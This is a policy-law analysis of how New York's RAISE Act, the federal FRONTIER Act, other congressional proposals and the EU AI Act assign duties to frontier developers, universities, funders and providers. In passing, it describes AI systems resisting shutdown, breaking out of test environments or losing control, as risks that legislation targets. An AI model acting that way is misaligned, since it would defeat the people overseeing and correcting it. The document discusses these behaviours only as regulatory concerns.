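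Suppose a software company with $2 billion in revenue gives $165 million to a private New York university with $3 billion in revenue, and a lab there trains a general-purpose model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. When the training ends, the lab gives the company the weights, and the company sells the public access to the model.

Under the June 2025 bill, nobody would have had duties while the lab was training the model. The university was exempt, and the company was not a large developer because the definition covered only a person that "has trained" a frontier model. If the university had given up all its rights at the handover, the company would have become the large developer. It would then have had to publish a safety protocol before releasing the model, and could not have released it if doing so would have created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The transfer clause would not have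 applied if the university had kept the right to use the model in its own research. Universities commonly reserve that right when they transfer inventions, so the clause would not have covered many ordinary deals. It would not have covered an exclusive licence either.

The enacted law has no transfer clause, but unlike the June bill, it covers anyone who "initiated the training". If the company asked the university for this particular model, a court could read that phrase broadly, as it also could under SB 53. The company would then be a large frontier developer from the start, whatever rights the university kept, and the university's exemption would not help it.

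If the lab conceived the project and the company only paid for it, the enacted law is weaker. Receiving the weights does not make the company a frontier developer, so it could sell access without publishing a report and would not have to report an incident. The university might owe a transparency report for the handover, because supplying a commercial product is arguably not academic research. But the handover would not require a report if the company takes the model mainly to develop it further, because that is not deployment.

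| Text | Arrangement | Who has duties during training | Who has duties after the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 bill, with transfer clause | University gives up all rights | Nobody | The company |
| June 2025 bill, with transfer clause | University keeps a right to use the model | Nobody | The university, if the handover is not academic research; otherwise nobody |
| Enacted law, no transfer clause | Company ordered the model | The company, if a court reads "initiated" broadly | The company, on the same reading |
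| Enacted law, no transfer clause | Lab conceived the model and company funded it | Nobody | The university, if the handover is deployment and not academic research; otherwise nobody |

Adding the old clause to the enacted law would bind the company in the last case only if the university gave up all its rights. A regulator could also use the "acting in concert" wording, which New York shares with Illinois, to treat a company and a lab that planned the training and release together as one frontier developer. The company might then have to meet the law's duties, because the exemption mentions universities but not groups that include them.

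### The AI Alliance's campaign

The best-known objection on behalf of universities came from the AI Alliance, an association of technology companies and research institutions that promotes open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify). In a letter to legislative leaders dated 10 June, the Alliance claimed to represent academic experts and nonprofits as well as developers (AI Alliance, 2025). In *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, published in The Verge, Hayden Field (2025) estimated that the Alliance had spent between $17,000 and $25,000 since 23 November on advertisements that may have reached more than two million people. In them, the Alliance warned that the Act would stifle job growth.

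The Alliance's members include Meta, IBM and Intel, as well as New York University, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon and Northeastern. Field asked the universities whether they knew about the advertising. Only Northeastern replied, and it gave no comment before publication. So their membership is poor evidence that they opposed the bill, which already exempted their academic research.

On its campaign page, the AI Alliance argued that the exemption overlooked how AI research works. It said companies had made most of the important advances, often in close collaboration with universities, but the bill exempted only the universities. It warned that companies might move their research out of the state or stop working with New York academics. The Alliance also complained that the exemption ignored the safety of models that universities produce, which is an argument for a narrower exemption.

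The threat to joint research was real but narrow. A company that moved its lab to New Jersey would still have had duties for any model it offered in New York, so moving would not have helped it with most commercial models. It could have avoided the law for a model it never released by keeping everything out of state, but a joint project on a New York campus would have brought that model back under the law. The bill's definition of "deploy" left out training, developing and evaluating a model, although the page said that the bill had no exception for research and development. The page also said that the bill bound developers who spent more than $5 million on computing, but left out the requirement of $100 million in total spending.

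Cameron D. Miller, a management professor at Syracuse University, made a more careful version of the argument in amNewYork's *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*. He thought the exemption was too ambiguous to protect partnerships that lead to commercial products, and he worried especially about Empire AI. His point about ambiguity was fair, but he also warned that developers would face delays while waiting for government approval, which the bill did not require.

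In a statement that the New York State Senate published in July 2025, the sponsors accused large technology companies and venture capitalists of running a "disinformation campaign". Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill, disputed the claim that developers would leave New York. It said that industry groups had made the same prediction about earlier state laws, including one on children's use of social media, and that companies had stayed for the market and the talent. This is a reasonable answer in general, but a company could stay in New York and still choose a university partner elsewhere. The 2026 rewrite addressed Miller's concern about Empire AI by exempting Empire AI completely, but the position of a company that trains a model jointly with a university remained as uncertain as before.

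## The federal FRONTIER Act and rival bills in Congress

Congress could replace the three state laws with a single definition of a developer. The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It keeps the states' threshold of 10^26 operations and their phrase "trained, or initiated the training of", but sorts developers by what they spend on AI as well as what they earn.

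### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House bill text has three tiers, and each tier includes the duties of those below it. Developers would recalculate both sums every month, including their affiliates' share.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
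| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

A revenue test misses labs funded mainly by investors. A lab with $120 million in sales and $2.5 billion in spending over three years would average $40 million a year in sales, far below the $500 million at which the heavier state duties begin, but it would be a large frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act. Spending is also a better guide to danger than sales, because chips and researchers produce capable models whether or not the models sell.

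The spending test also helps universities. A university with $3 billion in annual revenue that trained a single frontier model for $110 million would have the full set of duties in California, but it would stay in the federal bill's lowest tier because it would have spent far less than $1 billion on AI. Universities would therefore get much of the benefit of an academic exemption without anyone having to decide whether their research is academic.

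However, a developer must meet both the spending and revenue tests to reach a higher tier, so a lab that spends $3 billion and sells nothing stays in the lowest one. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* mentions SSI, a lab with a reported value of $32 billion. A lab like that would have only the lightest duties until it had earned $50 million in three years. It might reach that amount without a customer if "gross revenues", which the bill does not define, include interest, since $1 billion at 4 percent earns $40 million a year. The revenue test seems unnecessary, because an organisation that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford to write a safety framework.

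A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If computing became ten times cheaper, a lab could spend $100 million on work that now costs $1 billion, and only Congress could bring that lab into the large tier.

### A nonprofit with donated computing

A nonprofit lab might have $30 million in revenue over three years and train its models on $2 billion worth of computing time donated by a cloud company. At roughly $110 million per 10^26 operations, the donation covers about 1.8 × 10^27 operations, easily enough to train a frontier model. The lab's tier would depend on how a regulator treats the donation.

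The spending test counts amounts "paid or incurred", and the lab or its affiliates must have incurred them. Incurring a cost normally means becoming liable for it. The lab never owed anything for the machines, so on the natural reading it has incurred only its own bills, such as salaries, which fall far short of $1 billion. The bill adds that an amount counts however it appears in accounts or tax returns, but this does not bring in amounts the lab never incurred.

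The revenue test is also unclear. A charity's US tax return leaves out donated computing time, but its audited accounts generally show it at market value, as both income and an expense. The lab's tier could depend on which figures the regulator uses.

| Form of the gift | Revenue | AI spending incurred | Large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine time, treated as on a tax return | $30 million | The lab's own bills | No |
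| Machine time, valued at market prices | $2.03 billion | Over $2 billion | Yes |
| Cash for renting machines, if gifts count as revenue | $2.03 billion | Over $2 billion | Yes |
| Cash for renting machines, if gifts do not count | $30 million | Over $2 billion | No |

A donor could probably keep the lab in the lowest tier by giving computing time instead of money. A cloud company might do this unintentionally, since computing time is what it has to give. California's vetoed SB 1047 valued computing at market prices, but to prevent this, a similar rule here would have to apply to revenue as well as spending. If the lab earned $30 million every year, its revenue for the three-year period would be $90 million and only the spending test would matter.

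The cloud company would be a frontier developer of the lab's model only if it had "initiated" the training, another term that the bill leaves undefined. A company that donates computing for whatever the lab chooses to do has not initiated the training. It is easier to argue that a client or donor that asks for a particular model is covered under the federal bill than under California's SB 53, because the federal bill drops SB 53's condition that the person has used, or intends to use, the computing.

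Even if the cloud company is already a large frontier developer because of its own models, its framework would have to cover only its own frontier models. Paying for the lab's computing would not by itself make the lab's model one of them.

The lab would have few duties in the lowest tier, but unlike a small developer under the state laws, it could be fined for neglecting them. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation per day from any frontier developer, so a small lab that filed an incident report ten days late could face a $10 million penalty.

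### Affiliates "through an intermediary"

If the cloud company controlled the lab, the company's revenue and spending would normally count towards the lab's tier. But the bill defines an affiliate as an entity that, "through an intermediary", controls another entity, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. The state definitions also cover direct control. Read literally, the bill would treat the company as the lab's affiliate if it owned the lab through a holding company, but not if it owned the lab directly.

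Suppose a parent company with $4 billion in revenue spends $800 million on AI over three years, and its directly owned subsidiary spends $400 million and trains a frontier model. Together they have spent $1.2 billion, enough for the large tier. On the literal reading, only the subsidiary's own $400 million counts, so it stays in the lowest tier.

This is probably a drafting mistake. The sponsors' July summary, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, describes the tiers as "measured with affiliates" and does not mention intermediaries. The bill also shows signs of haste, such as references to lettered subsections in a numbered list of definitions. A court might therefore read "affiliate" in its usual sense, since there is no obvious reason to cover complicated corporate groups and leave out simple ones. But courts usually follow a definition that says what a term "means", and a company facing daily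 fines would argue for that reading.

Adding "directly or" to each part of the definition would correct it, but it is not yet clear whether the sponsors will do so. Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November 2026 but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Outside testers and licensed verifiers

The bill copies SB 53's rule that giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it is not deployment. As under SB 53, a nonprofit could therefore give a model to a company for further development without publishing a report. Without this exception, a company would have to publish its transparency report before a university lab could test the model, even though large developers must include their risk assessment results in that report.

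An outside tester has no reporting duty of its own unless it has trained a frontier model. It may report an incident voluntarily, because the bill opens the Commerce Department's confidential reporting channel to the public. The bill does not protect testers who do this from retaliation or from a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations of the Act (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*).

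Outside bodies would assess developers in the two higher tiers. As Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains, a large developer's auditor needs basic competence but no licence, and checks only whether the developer follows its own framework. A very large developer's verifier needs a federal licence and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. To get the licence, it must show independence from the AI industry, which may be difficult for a university lab or nonprofit that takes grants from AI companies.

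A verifier may subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists but remains fully responsible for the result. The subcontractor must meet every obligation that applies to the verifier for that part of the work, including conflict-of-interest rules. A lab that could not get a licence because of its funding might therefore also be unable to work as a subcontractor.

The bill has no similar rule for developers. It does not state that a company remains responsible when it hires a nonprofit to train a model, so the company's responsibility again depends on the word "initiated". A court might infer from this contrast that Congress did not intend to hold developers responsible for their contractors' work.

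Subcontractors may also be more exposed to lawsuits than the licensed verifiers that hire them. A licensed verifier is immune from most claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except where its wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. The bill does not clearly extend this immunity to subcontractors, so victims might be able to sue a small university team for ordinary negligence but not the firm that hired it.

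### No exemption for research

The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for research, universities or nonprofits. It defines a frontier developer as any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that meets the training test, and nonprofits can operate in interstate commerce. In a 1997 case about a Maine tax exemption, the Supreme Court applied the constitutional rules on interstate commerce to a nonprofit summer camp.

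The sponsors seem to have been thinking mainly of companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and an original co-sponsor, said the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" at the frontier, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

There is a good case against an exemption here. The lowest tier requires a short report and prompt notice of incidents such as theft or loss of control, and a university that can train a frontier model can manage both. Academics could still object that the government is setting conditions on when they may release their work, and that fines of $1 million a day are too high for a research group. A lower maximum fine for noncommercial developers would address the second objection, and the government would still receive the incident reports.

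The bill's emergency powers would apply to research partners more directly than its ordinary duties would. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, deployment or in-house use. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. A university lab working on the model with the developer would have to stop too. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring up to ten years in prison.

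The "in concert" wording would also cover a direct parent company that helped continue the work, even if "affiliate" is read literally. The order would extend to modified versions of the model. But it would probably not bind a lab that had downloaded the model and was working on it alone, because that lab would not be acting in concert with the developer.

### Whom the rival proposals cover

Anthropic's draft federal bill would probably cover some labs with no revenue. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that the company has shared the draft privately with members of Congress and that the draft builds on a framework from June. Under the framework, a developer of very large models would be covered if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. A nonprofit developer that spent $1.2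 billion in cash on this research in a year would be covered, whatever its income. A university's tuition and hospital income would not count toward the revenue threshold, because they don't come from AI.

Anthropic's spending threshold is about three times as high as the FRONTIER Act's, which averages $333 million a year. A lab that spent $600 million a year and earned $100 million would be a large frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act but would have no duties under Anthropic's framework. Anthropic's proposal would cover Anthropic itself but not some of its smaller competitors. It is unclear how either threshold treats donated computing.

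Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a further outline on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the outline would require companies to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Outside testers would have a stronger position than under the FRONTIER Act, because developers could not decline to invite them.

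Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* names the sponsors but gives no threshold for coverage. In July, Warner also used the name "SAFE AI Act" for a plan to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead the testing of AI models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

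Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a different SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Questions such as whether a funder "initiates" training, or whether donated computing counts as spending, can't be answered until there is a bill, because they depend on its exact wording.

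Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed requiring AI companies to obtain a federal charter, much as national banks do. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and smaller ones from a new federal authority. The framework does not define "AI company". Even if the term included nonprofits, the $1 billion threshold would be hard to apply to them because they have no shares and therefore no market value. The proposal does give certified nonprofits a role in testing AI systems already in use.

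Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would restrict AI systems based on what they can do. According to Crowell & Moring, it would bar the release of systems with abilities such as breaking into secured computers or resisting shutdown. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Because the ban depends on abilities rather than revenue or affiliates, it could apply to a university lab as easily as to a company, but someone would have to test the system first.

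### The effect on state laws

The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt some state laws by barring states from adopting or enforcing any that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The word "new" could support an argument that obligations already in force would survive, but the ban on enforcement and the sponsors' summary suggest otherwise.

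For pre-emption, the bill defines developers much more widely, including any entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model of any size. A nonprofit that designed a training method for a company would be a developer under this definition, so a state could not require it to report safety incidents. Unless it had also trained the model or initiated the training, it would not be a frontier developer and would have no federal duty to report either. New York could not solve this problem by restoring its old transfer clause, because a company that buys a model becomes its owner and so also counts as a developer.

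California's whistleblower rules for covered employees would probably survive, because whistleblower protection is not one of the three areas that would be pre-empted. New York's university exemption would remain in state law but lose most of its value, because a university that trained a frontier model would have federal duties anyway.

An earlier draft, which Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June, would have ended pre-emption after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). H.R. 9925 sets no end date. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, was still criticising the three-year provision in December because AI changes so quickly. His objection applies more strongly to H.R. 9925. On the same panel, Matt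 Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. His point is generally fair, but the three state laws already spare small developers the heavier duties.

Trahan's November revision would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. It may be hard to tell whether SB 53 is more protective than the FRONTIER Act, because their heavier tiers cover different developers. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and little AI spending is in the heavier tier only under SB 53, while a lab with $40 million in annual revenue and $2.5 billion in spending over three years is in it only under the FRONTIER Act. A court might therefore have to compare the laws one developer at a time.

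### Prospects in Congress

The U.S. House referred H.R. 9925 to its committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology on the day it was introduced. Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors by 18 November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by the end of November. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, but they report no change to the developer tiers.

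The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. The state laws stand for now. The main federal attempts to override them have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

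Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours strong AI rules, thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he is more doubtful about overriding a veto from President Trump, who opposes binding AI rules. That would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

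## The EU AI Act's research exclusion and its definition of a provider

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies to much smaller models than the American laws do. Its rules on general-purpose models, which the European Commission enforces, start at about 10^23 training operations, a thousandth of the US threshold. That much computing costs about $110,000, which a well-funded university group could afford. The rules also have no revenue threshold, so a university and a company that release the same model have the same obligations unless an exemption applies.

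The Act regulates models and systems separately. A model is the trained core, and a system, such as a chatbot, combines one or more models with an interface and other components. The provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. As *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains, substantial risk-management duties apply only if the model also has systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations. High-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or diagnose patients, have their own, longer list of requirements.

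### Two exclusions for research

Article 2(6) excludes from the Act any system or model "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose" of scientific research and development, along with its output. Putting a system into service means supplying it to a user for first use, or using it oneself in the EU, for its intended purpose. A university that builds a program to analyse cancer images and uses it only to study tumours in its own laboratory has no duties under the Act.

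Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on an AI system or model from the Act until the system or model goes on the market or into service. The exclusion applies regardless of motive, so a company developing a chatbot for sale benefits as much as a university does. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company that tries out an unfinished diagnostic program on hospital patients has to follow the Act's rules for such tests.

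The Act's recitals, its introductory paragraphs, are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the rest. Recital 25 (reproduced on the website AI Act Explorer) bases the exclusions on freedom of science but limits them. A product that comes out of research must comply once it is on the market or in service. A system outside the exclusions remains covered even if someone may use it for research, so a commercial product is not exempt just because its buyer is a scientist.

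Article 2(8) exempts any developer's work on an unfinished model, whatever its purpose. Article 2(6) also exempts use of the finished model, as long as science is the only purpose. Neither exemption depends on what kind of organization the developer is, unlike New York's exemption for accredited universities. A company's research department can therefore qualify under Article 2(6), but a charity that runs an advice chatbot cannot.

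### When the purpose changes

Projects often begin as science and become products, or the reverse. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) compares developers' purpose in building a system with their purpose in using it.

| Purpose when built | Purpose when used | Does Article 2(6) apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Science only | Science only | Yes |
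| Science only | Not science only | No |
| Not science only | Science only | Unclear |
| Not science only | Not science only | No |

Their example of the unclear case is a hospital team that starts to build a melanoma detector for patients, changes its mind, and finishes it purely as a research tool. Read literally, the research exclusion does not apply to the tool because of the abandoned plan, although the tool is now no more dangerous than one the team had always meant for research. A court could avoid this result by looking only at the team's purpose when it finished the system, since Article 2(8) excludes the earlier work from the Act anyway. The law is clearer for a university that buys a finished commercial detector and uses it only for research, because Recital 25 keeps that product within the Act.

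The exclusion ends when a research model becomes a product. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether the developers then lose it retroactively. Recital 25 suggests that they do not, because under it the duty to comply begins when the system reaches the market or goes into service.

Some duties still require information about how the model was trained. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, ask whether a trained model must be checked for compliance back to its origin, which they consider practically impossible. The provider of a general-purpose model must at least summarise the training data. A company that takes over a university's model will therefore need the lab's records, even though the lab had no duties when it trained the model. The company can ask for those records in the research agreement, but it can't recreate them if the lab never kept any.

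Partnerships with companies make "sole purpose" harder to judge. Meszaros and colleagues point out that some public funders require universities to find a company partner, even for research with no obvious application when it starts. A company's involvement probably does not defeat the exclusion by itself, but a contract giving the company the right to turn the model into a product would make it hard to argue that science was the only purpose. The partners could still rely on Article 2(8) until they put the model on the market or into service.

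### Whether companies could disguise commercial work as research

Liane Colonna, a legal scholar, warned in 2023 that companies might use the research exemption for regulatory arbitrage, arranging their affairs to fall under the lightest rules. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, report her argument that the exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research, and that it would be unfair for organisations to rely on it while keeping their results secret. Article 2(6) supports her first point, since it does not mention who funds or conducts the research. It does not require publication either, so her second point is more a criticism of the law than an interpretation of it.

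Yew and colleagues describe in more detail how a firm could exploit the exclusion. They call this "avoision", conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion that follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. The cost of compliance can tempt a firm to do this, with estimates as high as €400,000 for some systems and models.

In one of their scenarios, a firm does research under the exclusion and publishes nothing, or too little for anyone to reproduce the work. In another, it uses attractive research posts and patents to keep talent and ideas away from competitors, and complies with the Act only when it is ready to sell. Both may harm science or competition, which are among the Act's aims, but neither lets a firm sell an unregulated product. The firm could develop the same product under Article 2(8) without calling the work science.

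In their third, more worrying scenario, a firm moves work into its research department while knowing that data or models may leak into its products. Companies already train commercial models on data sets that nonprofits assembled for research. Calling the work research does not exempt the product, and its provider must still summarise the training data, but a regulator may find it hard to trace where the data and models came from.

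The exclusion of a research model's "output" may also help such a firm. It could use an exempt research model to write millions of examples, then train a commercial model on them. The Act would cover the commercial model, and the computing used to generate the examples would count towards its total. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total that a provider compares with the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

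The three scenarios are hypotheses, since the Act was too new for Yew and colleagues to have much evidence of how firms behave under it. The scenarios rely on comparisons with other laws, such as the research exemption in international whaling rules, under which Japan killed about 330 whales a year. That comparison is imperfect because whales die during the supposed research, whereas most of the harm from an AI product would come after the exclusion had ended.

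But some AI incidents could happen during research. Thieves might copy a powerful model from a laboratory, or a model might break out of a test environment and damage other people's computers. The Act might not apply if the developer used the model only for science, or had not yet released it or put it to use. New York's exemption leaves a similar gap for universities, but California and Illinois would require a frontier developer to report a serious enough incident even if it had not released the model. The arbitrage argument is strongest for these risks, although the gaps apply equally to laboratories that are not trying to avoid the law.

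### Academics who publish their models

Other critics think the exclusion protects researchers too little. In *Position*, Wernick and Meding (2025) conclude that it does not cover a researcher who publishes a model, even if the research had no commercial purpose and the download is free, because Article 2(6) mentions putting a model into service but not placing it on the market.

Publishing models is normal in machine learning, and major conferences encourage authors to release their code and models, usually on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. One of those conferences, ICML, also requires research to comply with the AI Act. The paper therefore warns that ordinary academics could face the same paperwork as Google or Meta, and fines of up to €15 million for breaching the rules on high-risk systems.

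The Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The Commission's Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law, takes this to mean supplying it in a business-related context. Regulators are to judge each case by factors such as how regularly the supplier provides the product and what they intend. A nonprofit can act commercially, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists usually do not count as commercial. A doctoral student who uploads one model with a paper seems closer to a hobbyist than to a commercial supplier.

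Wernick and Meding prefer a broad meaning that includes any professional activity. They argue that a narrow one would defeat the Act's purpose by exempting public bodies, which run many high-risk systems. But public bodies would still have duties under the narrow reading, because a public authority that uses its own system puts it into service, and the definition of that term does not mention commerce.

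The argument is stronger for general-purpose models, because the Act applies to them only once they are on the market. If releasing a model free of charge is not a commercial activity, a university could publish a very capable one and nobody would count as its provider under the Act.

The question will not matter for most academic uploads. A small, specialised model is not general-purpose, and the high-risk duties fall on providers of systems, so Wernick and Meding think researchers might reduce their legal exposure by publishing only a model's weights. An online demonstration carries more risk because adding an interface can turn a model into a system.

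Wernick and Meding estimate a more than 50 percent chance that the Act will affect research, mainly because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, made some medical research harder. Bizzaro and Napolitano also compare the Act to the GDPR, and add that small research centres often lack compliance staff. These predictions are reasonable, but neither paper includes a count of researchers who have withheld a model because of the Act.

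Wernick and Meding want the Commission to state when academic publication triggers duties and to give universities the concessions small businesses already have. They also accept Colonna's concern that a right to publish should not let companies escape a provider's obligations. A rule that satisfied both sides would have to distinguish what a university publishes for itself from what it publishes for a company, and the current text has no test for this.

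### Models that a company keeps for its own staff

A company could also use a powerful model only in-house, without putting it on the market. The Act does not expressly address this practice, which AI researchers call internal deployment. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act covers most internal deployment. He works at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models.

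For AI systems, he argues that putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", so a company whose European engineers use an in-house coding assistant has put a system into service.

General-purpose models are harder to bring under the Act, because it covers them only when they are on the market. Pistillo relies on Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff usually need some kind of system to work with a model, so this would cover most models in daily use.

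The same recital contains an exception, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The model duties do not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. A company could claim this exception for an assistant that summarises meetings, but the claim would be much weaker for one that helps design its next commercial model, because that work is arguably essential to a product. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give internal use as an example of placing a model on the market, subject to similar conditions.

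The company might instead claim that an in-house model exists only for scientific research into AI. Pistillo answers that Article 2(6) exempts models built specifically for science, while Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. He distinguishes the two using REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions on less than one tonne of a substance a year. Under REACH, product development can take place at full production scale.

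By analogy, a model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour is scientific, while a model that a company uses to improve its own training methods is part of product development. Pistillo admits that size is a doubtful test, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and scientific. Purpose is the better guide, but basic research into how models learn often improves products.

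He presents the question as open, and no court has ruled on it. His reading fits the text well for systems that staff in Europe use every day. It would also apply to a nonprofit research arm. If the arm supplied a chatbot to a company's engineers for their ordinary work, it would have put the chatbot into service and could not say that science was the sole purpose.

### "Develops or has developed": the client as provider

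Under Article 3(3), a provider is a person, public authority, agency or other body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed. It must also place the system or model on the market, or put the system into service, under its own name or trademark. A company that pays a nonprofit institute to train a model, and then sells the model under its own brand, is therefore the provider. California's SB 53 covers that company only if a court reads "initiated the training" broadly.

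The condition about the name is a weakness, however, because two partners could settle who bears the duties by deciding whose name goes on the release. If the company pays for the model and directs the work, but the institute releases it under the institute's name, the institute is the provider under the text and the company is merely a firm that builds on someone else's model.

Their choice would also affect the fine. The Commission can fine a provider that breaches the rules on general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €5 billion would risk up to €150 million, while an institute with an income of €40 million would risk up to €15 million. A €15 million fine could still bankrupt the institute, and the company would lose only its supplier.

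Article 25 of the Act is a partial remedy for high-risk systems. Someone who puts their name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies it, or gives another system a high-risk purpose can become subject to the provider's duties. The Act has no equivalent rule about names for general-purpose models.

Grants raise the same difficulty as in the American laws, because a company that funds a lab's general research has not obviously "had" a particular model developed. The result is often better in the EU, because the duties are less likely to fall on no one. Suppose the New York university, whose lab conceived a model and trained it with $165 million from a software company, supplied the weights in return for the money so that the company could sell the model in the EU. The university would itself have placed the model on the market, which would make it the provider. It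 would have the heavier duties, because the model was trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, 15 times the threshold for presuming systemic risk. Article 2(6) would not exempt it, because selling public access to a model is not scientific research. The university might not have expected these duties when it accepted the grant.

### The Commission's guidelines on shared work

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the duties of general-purpose model providers. They explain how the Commission intends to apply the Act, but they do not bind the EU's courts.

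| Arrangement | Provider, according to the guidelines |
|---|---|
| A company has a contractor develop a model and places it on the market itself | The company |
| A developer uploads its model to a repository that another firm hosts | The developer |
| A consortium develops a model and places it on the market | Usually the coordinator, sometimes the consortium itself |
| A developer clearly excludes the EU market, but another firm brings the model there inside its own product | The firm that brings it there |
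| A firm modifies another provider's model, using more than a third of the computing that trained the original | The firm, for its modification |

The rule on consortia makes the coordinator the default provider, whereas the US state laws do not name a default party for joint projects. The rule could still put the duties on the wrong member. Universities often coordinate publicly funded projects because the funder prefers it, even when a company supplies most of the data and engineers. The university would then have to document training it did not carry out, and it would need a contract obliging the company to cooperate. The guidelines also allow regulators to treat the consortium itself as the provider, depending on the facts.

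The host of a repository does not become a model's provider when someone else uploads the model there. The same reasoning should apply to a nonprofit that uploads a model on a company's behalf and under the company's name, because the nonprofit is doing a clerical task for the company. If the nonprofit presents the model as its own work, a regulator could reasonably treat the nonprofit as the provider.

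Suppose a lab places a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations on the market, and an unrelated company fine-tunes it with another 4 × 10^25. Under the one-third rule, the company becomes the provider of the modified model because it used half as much computing as the lab. The original model was already above 10^25, so the company also takes on the systemic-risk duties for its changes. The lab remains the provider of the original. In California, both organisations might fall outside the law, because neither used 10^26 operations alone.

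If the company used 2 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the original figure, it would have no duties as a provider of the model. A firm that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations if the model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not.

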